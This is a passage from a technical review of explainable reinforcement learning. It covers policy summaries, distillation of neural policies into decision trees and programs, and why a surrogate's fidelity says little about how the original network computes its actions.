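- how well such a model predicts the agent's actions in other episodes

They then tested only the last of these, which is itself a form of policy reconstruction. Their car drove well except in the leftmost lane, and 160 people judged which of two situations they would take over from it in. Those who had seen a high-scoring summary did better than those who had seen a low-scoring one (p = 0.02). The study did not include HIGHLIGHTS, so it can't show whether the new scores improve on older methods. In an earlier pilot, collisions dominated people's impressions. After seeing a summary with crashes, people tended to match it to other crashes, whatever the car's speed or use of lanes.

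### Summaries in words

All these methods leave viewers to find the pattern themselves. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses a language model to find it. A rule-based program describes each observation and action in words, and GPT-4 Turbo summarises the descriptions from 50 episodes. Admoni and colleagues generated ten summaries for each agent and chose a moderately typical one, to avoid both vague generalities and details found in only one summary.

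The agents moved around small gridworlds with keys, doors and obstacles. The model described one agent, which could see only nearby squares, as following the wall on its right. It described another agent's behaviour as unstructured. That agent acted at random, and the researchers had included it to test the model on behaviour without a pattern. Six experts also wrote summaries. The model's summaries covered 81 per cent of the experts' points, and the experts accepted 82 per cent of the model's points, with partial matches counted as half in both figures. One of the points they rejected was that an agent "frequently checks for walls", which no expert had seen it do.

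In a study with 192 people, 75.5 per cent thought the text was better than HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips for understanding the agent, but they were no better at picking out the right agent from three videos when they used it. By contrast, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), which studied agents working as a team, found that 20 people answered questions better with a new kind of summary than with the baseline, but rated it only slightly higher, and only for completeness.

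Several readers of the text summaries said that they liked being told why the agent acted as it did. One believed they had learned about the "code" it was using, such as always turning right at a wall. But the language model was given only descriptions of behaviour and the running reward, not the agent's network, so any reason it gave was a guess. Fluent prose makes such guesses hard to tell from observations. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) tries to limit invented reasons by first fitting a decision tree to the agent's behaviour. The language model then explains a single decision from the path it takes through the tree, although the tree only approximates the agent's policy.

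### Dangers that never reach the summary

HIGHLIGHTS relies on the agent's own Q-values, so errors in them affect which states it selects. Suppose the true values in state B are 3, 2 and −7, but the agent wrongly estimates them as 3, 2 and 2.5. The state's importance falls from 10 to 1, and it will probably drop out of the summary. Summaries therefore tend to omit dangers that the agent hasn't learned about. Amir and Amir suspected that poor Q-values made the summaries of their less-trained agents less useful. They suggest combining the importance estimates of several agents, which would help only if the agents don't all make the same errors.

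A failure must also occur in the recordings before any method can select it. If it happens in one episode in a thousand, 50 episodes have about a 5 per cent chance of containing it, and reaching a 95 per cent chance takes about 3,000. ASQ-IT has the same limitation, because a query can find only what is in the library.

Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, look for unusual behaviour by changing where the agent starts. Their evolutionary search, REACT, keeps ten starting positions and repeatedly alters and recombines them. It favours positions that lead to runs that differ from the others, based on the route, the variety of states visited and how certain the policy is of its actions.

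Altmann and colleagues tried REACT on an agent that had learned to cross a grid with holes from a single starting square. The agent performed perfectly from that square, so a viewer could easily think it had mastered the grid. The starting squares that REACT found led to a much wider range of results. This advantage shrank as agents improved, and for a fully trained robot arm the results varied no more than they did from random starting positions. Altmann and colleagues did not test whether the runs help people understand an agent. The search can also find failures from positions that the agent would never reach in use, and these may not matter.

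### One clip, two explanations

Clips show what an agent did but not why. In the Treasure Grid, the short-sighted agent (γ = 0.3) and the agent trained with clipped rewards both step left from column 2, so a viewer cannot tell from a clip of that move which fault caused it.

A clip from column 3 would distinguish the two agents. The short-sighted agent goes right there, while the other agent goes left because it values the small treasure at 0.99 and the large one at 0.98. But neither agent reaches column 3 from column 2. Even if the recordings included column 3, HIGHLIGHTS would rank column 2 higher for the short-sighted agent, because the importance is 6 in column 2 and about 0.8 in column 3. Most of that 6 comes from a pit the agent would never enter. DISAGREEMENTS would find the column 3 state if someone started the agents there. An ASQ-IT user would also find it if they suspected short-sightedness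 and had recordings from that column.

Some researchers place reward bars or saliency maps beside the clips to partly explain why the agent acts as it does. Clips alone can rule out an explanation only if it predicts behaviour different from what they show. If two networks make the same moves in every situation but compute them differently, no selection of clips will let a viewer distinguish them.

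## How is a neural policy turned into a decision tree or a program?

A decision tree gives an action for every situation, whereas viewers of clips have to guess what the agent would do in situations the clips don't show. Each node of the tree is either a yes-or-no test, such as whether the ball is above the paddle, or a leaf, which names an action. Each answer to a test leads to another node.

Researchers get a tree from a trained network by policy distillation, in which they fit a surrogate (the student) to the choices of the network (the teacher). Many intend to run the student instead of the network, so they care about the reward it earns as well as its fidelity to the network.

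### Why recorded examples are not enough

The simplest form of distillation is behaviour cloning, in which the student learns only from recordings of the teacher's own runs. In the Treasure Grid, for example, the agent with γ = 0.99 walks right four times when it starts in column 2, so every recorded action is "right". A tree with a single leaf, "right", has perfect fidelity on these states.

Now suppose something pushes the student up one row. The student walks right until it reaches the wall, directly above the large treasure, and stays there. The teacher would have stepped down from that square, but it never visited it, so the recordings contain no example of that move.

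A student's own mistakes can also take it off course. If it errs on 1 per cent of steps and never recovers from an error, it spends an average of about 37 steps of a 100-step episode off course, compared with one if it recovers immediately. Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that, because such errors compound, the loss has a bound that grows with the square of the episode's length.

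Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). After a first round of cloning, the student acts and the teacher labels the states the student reaches. A new student then trains on all the data collected so far, and the process repeats. In the Treasure Grid, the teacher would label the square above the treasure "down", and the next tree could test whether the agent is in column 6. The general version in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) lets the teacher share control with the student, as long as the teacher's average share shrinks towards zero.

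DAgger doesn't work from recordings alone, because the teacher has to label new states. In one of the original tests, a racing game, the teacher was a person. Labelling thousands of unfamiliar states is tedious for a person, but a network can do it quickly.

### VIPER and the cost of a mistake

DAgger treats all disagreements with the teacher alike, although some cost far more than others. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, use the teacher's Q-values to distinguish them. Their algorithm, VIPER, repeats four steps:

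1. Run the latest tree (in the first round, the teacher) and record the states it visits.
2. Label these states with the teacher's actions and add them to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from all the data, choosing each example with probability proportional to its weight.
4. Fit a new tree to this training set.

At the end, VIPER keeps whichever tree performed best in testing. The weight of a state is

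w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the return the teacher expects from s and the minimum runs over the actions. If the teacher always takes the action with the highest Q-value, this is the same quantity that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips. For the far-sighted agent in the Treasure Grid, column 2 has a weight of 9.70 − (−5) = 14.70, because one wrong move ends in the pit. Column 3 has a weight of only about 0.2, since a wrong move there just wastes two steps. If the data contain both squares equally often, VIPER draws column 2 about 75 times as often as column 3.

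The tree-fitting algorithm, CART, builds the tree from the top down, splitting the examples with one test at a time. Each test compares a feature with a threshold, and CART picks the test that best separates the actions. A common measure of how mixed a group remains is 1 − Σp², where p is the share of examples with each action. It is 0.5 for an even mix of two actions and 0 when all the actions are the same. VIPER's training set consists mostly of states where a wrong action could lose a lot of reward, so CART uses most of its tests to choose the right actions in those states.

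The weight comes from a lemma about lost reward. Suppose the student chooses one action at time t and the teacher takes over afterwards. The loss from that action is

ℓₜ(s, π) = Vₜ(s) − Qₜ(s, π(s)),

where π is the student's policy and both values belong to the teacher. Let ℓ(π) be the average of this loss over the T steps of an episode, in the states that the student visits. Then

T ℓ(π) = J(π) − J(π*),

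where π* is the teacher's policy. J is a cost, equal to the expected return from the start with its sign reversed. If the teacher expects 20 and the student 13, their costs are −20 and −13. The right-hand side is therefore −13 − (−20) = 7, the reward lost by using the student.

An episode with no chance events and a reward only at the end shows why the lemma holds. The student's first action reduces the return still available to the teacher from 20 to 18, its second leaves it at 18, and its third reduces it to 13. The losses of 2, 0 and 5 add up to 7, the difference between 20 and 13. The intermediate values cancel in the same way in the general proof.

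This loss is hard to minimise directly, so VIPER treats every wrong action as the worst one available. The weighted error can't be smaller than the true loss, so a student with little weighted error in the states it visits must lose little reward. Bastani and colleagues also prove a performance guarantee for training with the weights, but it requires a convex loss (one with no false minima), which trees don't have. The bound on lost reward therefore applies to any tree that VIPER produces, but VIPER isn't guaranteed to find a tree with little weighted error.

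Bastani and colleagues also show that the student that agrees most with the teacher can earn less reward than one that agrees less. In their example, the teacher walks left along a corridor and then steps down to a large reward. A student that always goes left disagrees with the teacher in just one state it visits, but it misses the step down and gets no reward. A student that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere, yet reaches a reward nearly as large at the other end.

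### What Bastani and colleagues could prove

In Atari Pong, VIPER's trees were much smaller than DAgger's for the same score:

| Score (maximum 21) | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

This advantage may not hold in general. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, found that trees of the same size scored about the same in Pong with or without the weights. They suggest several possible reasons, including that their trees could compare two features in one test and that their trees were limited by number of leaves rather than depth.

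Bastani and colleagues wanted small trees mainly for formal verification, which means proving that a policy has some property in every situation covered by a mathematical model. They applied it to a simplified Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. Their 31-node tree had played perfectly in 50 test games, but the solver Z3 found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle could move back and forth and miss the ball. Adding one test at the top of the tree fixed the fault, as did making the paddle slightly longer. With either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the controller never loses as long as the ball's vertical speed stays above a set minimum.

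The teacher network did not fail from that starting position, so distillation introduced the fault. A proof about a tree therefore applies to a system that runs the tree, but not automatically to the network.

The other proofs covered less. For cart-pole, where a moving cart balances a pole, Z3 verified that the pole stays up for the first ten steps under a linear approximation of the physics. Neither the network nor the tree made from it was stable in the stricter sense of settling at the upright position. The researchers proved stability only for another tree, distilled from a conventional controller, and only for small disturbances. They had no equations for Atari Pong, so they measured how far the inputs could change before the action changed. This took under three seconds for each of five states. A verification tool for neural networks took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of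 these states and ran out of time after an hour on the fifth.

### When a small tree shouldn't copy its teacher

Even with VIPER's weights, a student may use up its tests on imitating behaviour it can't carry out. Vos and Verwer (2023) show this in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, using a 12-by-12 frozen lake with holes. The optimal teacher often crosses the right-hand side of the lake. VIPER's student, a tree limited to seven tests, had leaves for that side but hardly ever got there, and it fell into holes on the left.

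OMDT builds a decision tree without imitating a teacher policy. It encodes the task and the limit on tree size as one optimisation problem, and a solver searches for the tree with the highest expected return. The paper that introduced OMDT compares it with VIPER on 13 small tasks, using a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best possible policy of any size. With two hours per task, OMDT did at least as well as VIPER on 11, and trees with seven tests were enough for nearly optimal behaviour on eight. On the frozen lake, OMDT scored 0.68 and VIPER 0.19, but on noughts and crosses, the largest task, VIPER scored 0.80 and OMDT 0.43.

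OMDT needs a complete table of states, rewards and transition probabilities, whereas VIPER needs only a simulator and a teacher. OMDT's trees also can't be used to explain an existing network, since they aren't fitted to one.

### Policies written as programs

A decision tree normally uses only its current inputs, while a program can also use past ones. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) write policies in a small language designed for them. It has arithmetic, if-statements, a *peek* operation that looks up a sensor reading from a given moment, and a *fold* operation that combines a series of readings, for example by adding them.

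Even this language allows far too many programs to search, so a person supplies a sketch, a template that restricts the program's form and leaves gaps for the search to fill. For a simulated racing car, the sketch let the program switch between PID controllers, standard engineering devices that correct an error according to its current size, its recent total and its rate of change. The search had to find when to switch and what numbers to use.

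Neurally directed program search starts from a trained network and a set of recorded sensor histories. It then improves a first program in rounds:

- The current program drives a lap, and the network labels the sensor histories from that lap with the actions it would have taken.
- The search tries programs with a similar structure, tunes their numbers, and keeps the one whose actions are closest to the network's on all the histories so far.
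- It stops when the reward no longer improves.

The first step uses a variant of DAgger's solution. Verma and colleagues imitate the network because small edits to a program can change its reward abruptly, so reward is a poor guide for a direct search.

One of the resulting programs controls acceleration. It had 29 sensors available and uses two, the engine speed and the car's position across the track. If the car is almost exactly on the centre line, the program aims for an engine speed of 0.44 on the simulator's scale, and otherwise for 0.40. The lap times show how much each part of the method contributed:

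| Driver | Easier track | Harder track |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0:54 | 1:50 |
| Program from the full method | 1:02 | 2:39 |
| Program without if-statements | 1:02 | 2:45 |
| Search without the network | 2:07 | No finisher |
| Search without the new histories | No finisher | No finisher |
| Search without the sketch | No finisher | No finisher |

"No finisher" means twelve hours of searching produced no program that could complete the race. The if-statements made little difference, so most of the skill came from a single well-tuned controller of a kind engineers already knew.

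The programs were slower than the network but steered more smoothly, and they completed four unfamiliar tracks on which the network crashed. When two important sensors failed half the time, the program for the easier track covered 1,976 metres before crashing, while the network covered 21. These results are good reasons to use the program for racing, but they also show that it is a different policy, so someone couldn't use it to find out why the network crashed on a new track that the program completed.

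Verma and colleagues also proved a limit on how abruptly the acceleration can change when the engine speed is nearly steady. They could not have verified the network in reasonable time with 2018 tools, because its layers were 600 units wide and one leading verifier had been tested only on networks up to 300 units wide.

A readable program is also easy to edit. INTERPRETER, a tool Kohler and colleagues built in 2024, turns distilled trees into Python code. In the submarine game Seaquest, the reward doesn't encourage the agent to bring rescued divers to the surface. The researchers added one line that makes the submarine go up when it has a diver on board. The share of games in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6 to 98.5 per cent.

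### How readable are the results?

Researchers usually measure a tree's readability by counting its nodes, but node counts can't be used to compare a tree with an equation. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) looked for a measure that works for both. They distilled about 40,000 policies of four types: linear formulas, ordinary trees, oblique trees (whose tests can combine several features) and very small neural networks.

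They used two proxies for simulatability. The time a computer takes to choose one action represents the effort of working out a single decision by hand, and the policy's size in bytes represents the effort of reading all of it. Before measuring, they "unfolded" each policy into plain Python that does one operation at a time, because fast mathematical libraries otherwise made policies of very different sizes look equally simple.

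Trees were more readable than networks when readability was measured by time per decision, because a decision follows only one path through the tree. A compact network could be more readable than a tree when the measure was size. No type of policy gave the best balance of reward and readability on every task. A small network did best in Lunar Lander and a tree did best in Pong. No student of any type solved Seaquest, which has 180 inputs. The study also confirmed that DAgger generally produces better students than behaviour cloning.

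The two measures broadly agree with earlier user studies, but Kohler and colleagues did not check them with human participants. Neither measure shows whether a reader could understand a policy's tests, because a computer takes no longer to process a meaningless feature than a meaningful one.

Recent trees are often far too large to read in full. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, distilled networks that control a team of simulated drones into decision trees. With a maximum depth of 15, each drone's tree had about 1,800 tests and as many leaves. A reader could follow any one decision in at most 15 steps but could hardly take in the whole policy. Fidelity was 97.9 per cent, and increasing the depth to 20 raised it by only 0.4 percentage points while more than doubling the number of tests. For human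 auditors, Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting the branches that matter for safety, which have 8 to 15 nodes.

They used the full trees for verification. A probabilistic model of a five-drone team met 16 of their 18 requirements, including a collision risk below 1 per cent (the calculated risk was 0.3 per cent). To relate this to the networks, they derived a worst-case bound, in which the networks' risk is at most the trees' risk plus the episode length times the rate of disagreement. With 200 steps and 2.1 per cent disagreement, the added term is 4.2, which makes the bound useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. They therefore also simulated the networks and measured a collision rate of 0.2 per cent. This is reassuring, but it does not prove that the networks' risk is below 1 per cent.

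Limiting a tree's size can cost a lot of reward. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, allowed each tree up to 1,024 leaves:

| Task | Network's return | Tree's return |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d (walking robot) | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| Swimmer (swimming robot) | 355 | 355 |
| Lunar Lander | 149 | 233 |

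Size is probably not the only problem for the running robot, since INTERPRETER matched its teacher on HalfCheetah with oblique trees, though it also failed on Walker2d. In Lunar Lander the tree did better than its teacher, perhaps because simplifying an overfitted policy helped it generalize.

Ringer and Tokic then pruned the trees. Their most successful method counts how often the policy visits each node, removes the least-visited nodes and runs the policy again. If the return falls too far, it restores the nodes and tries removing half as many. In a version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls, a tree cut from 1,024 leaves to 32 earned 206 on average, compared with 237 before pruning. The method may remove a branch that handles a rare emergency, because that branch gets few visits and the return check protects it only if the emergency occurs in the test runs.

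A tree can also match its teacher's return but behave differently. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a cart-pole tree in which each leaf applies a fixed force. Because the tree can't make the fine corrections that let the network hold the pole upright, the pole swings within a small range while the force switches direction, sometimes rapidly.

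### Where the named features come from

A readable tree needs named features, such as the height of the ball, but a network that plays from the screen receives only pixels. In Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues gave the tree positions and velocities extracted from the images, while its teacher received the images themselves. INTERPRETER's trees get object coordinates from the Atari game's memory. A robot with a camera has no such memory, so it would need a separate vision system, and that system's mistakes would end up in the tree's inputs.

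Someone also has to choose which features the tree receives. If the list for Seaquest leaves out the oxygen gauge, no tree can learn to surface for air. A similar problem arises in Ms. Pac-Man, where some object detectors treat the maze walls as background.

The choice of features can matter more than the size of the tree. Farooq and Iqbal's trees reached only 78.2 per cent fidelity on the drones' 14 raw inputs. Features that the researchers designed, such as the distance to the nearest target, raised fidelity to 97.9 per cent at the same depth.

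The feature names in a tree can mislead when features are correlated. In Pong, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are 99.9 per cent correlated, so a tree can use either one with almost the same results. One of the six tests in INTERPRETER's Pong program used the opponent's paddle. When Kohler and colleagues replaced it with the ball, the program played the normal game equally well and also coped with an opponent that stopped moving after each shot.

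### Putting a tree into words

Even a single path through a large tree can be hard for someone outside the field to follow, so *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* uses a language model to explain the path. The main test was a simulated search-and-rescue mission in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The agents followed hand-written strategies, so the researchers knew the right explanation for every move.

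The hardest cases were moves that fitted two strategies: exploring every room first, or clearing rubble along the way. When the agents were exploring first, GPT-4 identified the strategy in 18 of 20 such cases if it was given the decision tree's path. It identified none if it was given a record of states and actions instead, or no information about behaviour, because it assumed that a rescue agent would prioritise rescuing. Even with the path, it identified the agent's specific goal in only 7 of the 20 cases.

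A path contains only the tests that led to the current action, which limits what the language model can infer about later actions. When an agent in the rescue-first condition was about to complete a goal, the model predicted the agent's next move correctly in 8 of 20 cases when given the path, and in 15 of 20 when given the record of states and actions. The paths did reduce the number of invented details, which matters because the 29 people in a follow-up study couldn't reliably spot such details.

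## What does a surrogate's agreement with a network show about the network?

People often read a distilled tree as an account of the network it came from. The usual evidence for reading it this way is its fidelity, which can be written as

F = (1/|S|) Σ 1[π̂(s) = π(s)]

Here S is the set of test states, π is the network's policy and π̂ is the surrogate's. The bracket is 1 if the actions match and 0 otherwise. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists comparisons of this kind going back to 1995. Continuous actions almost never match exactly, so *ORCAID* (2026), which turns control policies into rules, measures the mean squared difference between the actions instead.

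### Which states are in the test

The formula does not specify S. Suppose a driving agent spends 98 per cent of its time on open road, where a surrogate matches it 99 per cent of the time. It spends the other 2 per cent close to other cars, where the surrogate matches it half the time. Fidelity over the agent's own driving is 98 per cent, but over a test set with equal numbers of both kinds of state it is 74.5 per cent.

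In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) found a similar effect in a small classifier rather than an agent. He fitted a separate surrogate around each of 50 points where the classifier's output was close to 50 per cent. The mean squared difference between the surrogate's probability and the classifier's was 0.109 near those points and 0.054 over the wider neighbourhoods. The wider average therefore understated the error near the points the surrogates were meant to explain.

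High fidelity can also come cheaply. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, distilled agents trained by three different algorithms. In two Atari games, the agent trained by one of these algorithms took the same action at every step, so a surrogate could match it perfectly by repeating that action. Burger's remedy is to compare the surrogate with a simple reference model:

skill = 1 − (surrogate's disagreement) / (reference's disagreement)

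A skill of 1 means perfect agreement with the network, and 0 means that the surrogate does no better than the reference.

One impressive result looks more modest when compared with a rule that always chooses the same action. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) distilled a decision tree from an agent that switches connections in a simulated grid with 14 substations. The tree matched the network's preferred action, out of 219 possible actions, in 78.3 per cent of test states. But a single leaf, which always gives the same action, covered 89.6 per cent of the samples. If it covers the same share of test states, the other leaves cover only 10.4 per cent, so a rule that always chose this action would match the network at least 67.9 per cent of the time (78.3 − 10.4). The tree's skill relative to that rule is then at most 1 − 21.7/32.1,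 or about 0.32.

In every test state, at least one line also carried more than 85 per cent of its limit, so the 78.3 per cent doesn't describe calmer periods. For data dominated by one class, *Unifying VXAI* describes calculating fidelity separately for each class. Doing the same for each of an agent's actions would show whether the tree matches the agent in the unusual states where it chooses a less common action.

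### One disagreement in a hundred steps

A surrogate that agrees with a network on 99 per cent of steps may sound almost identical to it. Over an episode of 100 steps, however, the probability of no disagreement at all is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

so about 63 per cent of episodes contain at least one. For 99 per cent of episodes to be free of disagreement, the two would have to agree on 99.99 per cent of steps.

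This calculation assumes that every step has the same 1 per cent chance of disagreement, independently of the other steps. Real disagreements tend to cluster, because they recur in the same kinds of state. If they all fell in one episode out of a hundred, the other 99 would have none, and fidelity would still be 99 per cent.

The 99 per cent agreement must also hold in the states the surrogate itself reaches, which recordings of the network may not include. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, even the tree that kept the cart-pole swinging closely matched its network's forces on recorded states.

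Fidelity counts every disagreement equally, regardless of how much return the surrogate loses by it. In column 2 of the Treasure Grid with γ = 0.99, a surrogate loses as much return by stepping into the pit once as by taking about 76 needless detours upwards. VIPER's weights are meant to prevent errors that lose this much, but a fidelity score doesn't show whether they have.

### High fidelity with poor reward, and the reverse

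Several experiments have compared a surrogate's fidelity with how well it performs. Qian and Zhao (2026) extended SILVER, a method that combines surrogates with Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among the inputs. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, they fitted trees and regression formulas to agents for two Atari games, using at most 153 states at the boundaries between actions. Having so few examples may explain odd results. For the follow-up, *ReShap*, Qian and colleagues trained on all the states the agents visited in 1,000 episodes, and fidelity still did not correspond to reward in Lunar Lander.

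In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) studied networks that predict quantities such as medical insurance costs, so his results don't concern agents. He measured both fidelity and accuracy by R², the share of variation that a model accounts for.

| Surrogate | Copied from | Fidelity | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (Qian and Zhao) | Ms. Pac-Man agent | 82.9% | Noticeably less reward than the agent |
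| Tree (Qian and Zhao) | Road Runner agent | 54.7% | Slightly more reward than the agent |
| Tree (Qian and colleagues) | Lunar Lander agent | 78.0% | 45.6% of the agent's return |
| Logistic regression (Qian and colleagues) | The same Lunar Lander agent | 73.0% | 198.4% of the agent's return |
| Tree (Dmitruka and Freivalds) | Power-grid agent | 78.3% | 59 of 100 runs completed (agent: 37) |
| Linear formula (Eshbaugh) | Insurance-cost network, not an agent | R² = 0.92 | R² = 0.67 on real costs (network: 0.87) |

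Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That makes sense for someone who wants a new controller. But a formula that earned twice the Lunar Lander agent's return can't show much about why the agent flew badly, because it must have acted differently at moments that mattered. The agent was also one of the weaker ones, and a large percentage gain is easier when the original return is low.

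In Eshbaugh's insurance example, a linear formula fitted directly to the real costs reached an R² of 0.78, compared with the surrogate's 0.67. The surrogate reproduced most of what the network did but missed the part that made the network more accurate than a linear formula. In a second test, on house prices, he trained the models on middle-income areas. Fidelity was about 0.65 both there and in the richest tenth of areas, but the surrogate predicted prices less accurately than the network in the middle-income areas and more accurately in the richest. The network's own accuracy had fallen in the richest areas, and the fidelity score did not reflect this.

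A surrogate can also rely on different inputs than the network does. Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled the values of each input to see how much it mattered. The load on one particular line mattered most to the network, while the surrogate tree relied most on which of a substation's conductors a certain piece of equipment was connected to. An engineer who read the tree to find out which inputs the network relied on would probably get the wrong answer. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because shuffling is unreliable when inputs are correlated, and switching a connection changes the load on the lines.

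### Two networks, one tree

Even perfect fidelity would not show how a network chooses its actions. Two hypothetical networks for the Treasure Grid both receive the agent's square and the positions of the treasures and pits. One stores a move for each square and ignores the rest of its input. The other searches through possible routes across the board and takes the first step of the best one. Every test episode uses the same board, and the networks choose the same action in every state tested.

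An algorithm that fits a tree receives only pairs of states and actions. These pairs are identical for the two networks, so with the same settings the algorithm produces the same tree for both, with the same fidelity. Only one of the networks plans ahead, and the tree can't show which one.

If the two treasures change places, the network with stored moves still walks right from column 2 and collects the small treasure, while the searching network steps left and collects the large one. The tree also predicts a move to the right, because the treasures never moved in its training data and a tree can't split examples on an input that never varies. It therefore matches the first network but not the second, although its fidelity to both was perfect before the swap.

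Testers could tell these two networks apart by moving the treasures, but that would not work for every such pair. A board with one large treasure, one small one and one pit has 42,840 possible layouts, each with 33 free squares, so a network with about 1.4 million stored moves could match the searching network on all of them. Training is unlikely to produce such a network if it covers only a small fraction of the layouts. Success on unfamiliar boards is therefore some evidence of a general method, especially in a network too small to store so many moves. This evidence comes from testing the network itself, and the tree adds nothing to it.

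Philosophers of mind use a similar contrast. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) compares a system of two interacting variables with a table that stores the system's output for every sequence of inputs. It argues that anyone who finds the two variables in the table is reading them into it, unless the table's own workings support that interpretation. Similarly, someone who treats the tests in a surrogate decision tree as steps in the network's computation may be reading into the network steps that it doesn't perform.

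In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved a version of the argument for two tiny networks, neither of them an agent. One has loops between its units and the other is a one-way chain. If an experimenter sets the input and reads the output after a fixed delay, both networks give identical distributions of outputs, so no number of such trials can distinguish them. Recording a single unit inside the network gives odds of 20 to 1 on which network it is in about 17 trials.

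He and colleagues also trained 30 networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were perfectly accurate. The smallest group of units that carried the answer had two members in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Perfectly accurate networks can therefore differ in their internal arrangement, although these counts don't show that they use different algorithms.

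### Agents that match until the task changes

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) provide the most direct evidence from agents in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. They trained 100 networks to imitate the same expert in a simulated taxi task, changing only the random seed that set each network's starting weights. The taxi had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. Using a model checker, a program that works out every state a policy can reach and the probability of reaching it, they proved that 82 of the networks behaved identically and always completed the five jobs.

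Gross and colleagues then ranked the inputs by how strongly a small change in each would affect a network's output. The rankings differed among the 82 networks, with fuel second in some and the taxi's horizontal position second in others. Next, they took five networks that had behaved identically and increased the number of jobs the taxi had to complete. The table gives the probability of completing them all.

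| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 |

A tree fitted to the states these networks reach in the five-job task would be the same for all of them, so it couldn't be used to predict that network 1 would always fail at seven jobs and network 2 would always succeed. The input rankings are weaker evidence, since little can be inferred about how a network uses an input from its sensitivity to that input. Gross and colleagues didn't test whether the rankings could have been used to predict the failures.

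Researchers had already seen simplified versions of small transformers, the type of network behind language models, fail on unfamiliar data. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained transformers to close nested brackets correctly. They then simplified part of each network's attention mechanism, which selects the earlier symbols relevant to predicting the next one. When they reduced that part to four dimensions, the simplified version made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often made different predictions.

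A different simplification, which made the network attend to just one earlier symbol, matched the original on new arrangements but did slightly better than it on deeper nesting. A person relying on the simplified models would have underestimated the network in one case and overestimated it in the other. These models kept most of the original network, whereas a distilled tree keeps none of it. The same concern applies to sparse autoencoders when they stand in for a network's activations.

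A stricter test than fidelity is to change the input and see whether the surrogate and the network respond alike. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to 11 language models to see whether one model could stand in for another. The researchers removed sentences from yes-or-no questions and measured how far each model's answer shifted. For the typical pair of models, the squared correlation was 0.72 between their answers but only 0.45 between the shifts. Models that agreed on an answer often depended on different sentences. The same test would reveal that a surrogate tree ignores an input used by the network it imitates, provided that the testers change that input. It couldn't distinguish two networks that respond alike to every change.

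### Running the tree instead of the network

These objections don't apply if the tree replaces the network. The tree is then the policy, so a person who reads its tests is reading the rule that picks the actions. Its agreement with the discarded network no longer matters, and engineers can verify the tree directly, as Bastani and colleagues did for their simplified version of Pong.

The power-grid tree is a plausible candidate. It kept the grid running longer than its teacher did, and its first tests concern connections, which operators already reason about. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that it did better partly because it always chooses the same action in the same state, whereas the half-trained network sometimes picked poor actions at random. But they did not formally verify the tree. In one run it briefly pushed a line more than 20 per cent past its limit, and they recommend separate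 safety checks before anyone uses it on a real grid.

Approving a network after reading its tree is risky if the network stays in control. High fidelity supports predictions of what the network will do in states like those tested, but neither the tree's list of important inputs nor a proof about the tree carries over to the network. An engineer can still use the tree to choose an experiment. If the tree first checks how a piece of equipment is connected, she can change only that input to the network. If the network's action stays the same in every state she tries, the network probably doesn't base its action on that input.

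## What do causal models of an agent's actions explain?

Causal models are meant to explain what an agent's action is for. They trace the action's effects through the environment to a reward, and that chain of effects serves as the reason for the action. A surrogate tree, by contrast, might show that an agent builds barracks whenever it has fewer than three, without showing what the barracks are for.

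### Fruit, vitamin C and scurvy

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations, and each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of its direct causes. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of sailors, who get vitamin C from fruit and get scurvy without it. If every variable is simply true or false, two equations are enough:

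vitamin C = fruit or another source

scurvy = no vitamin C

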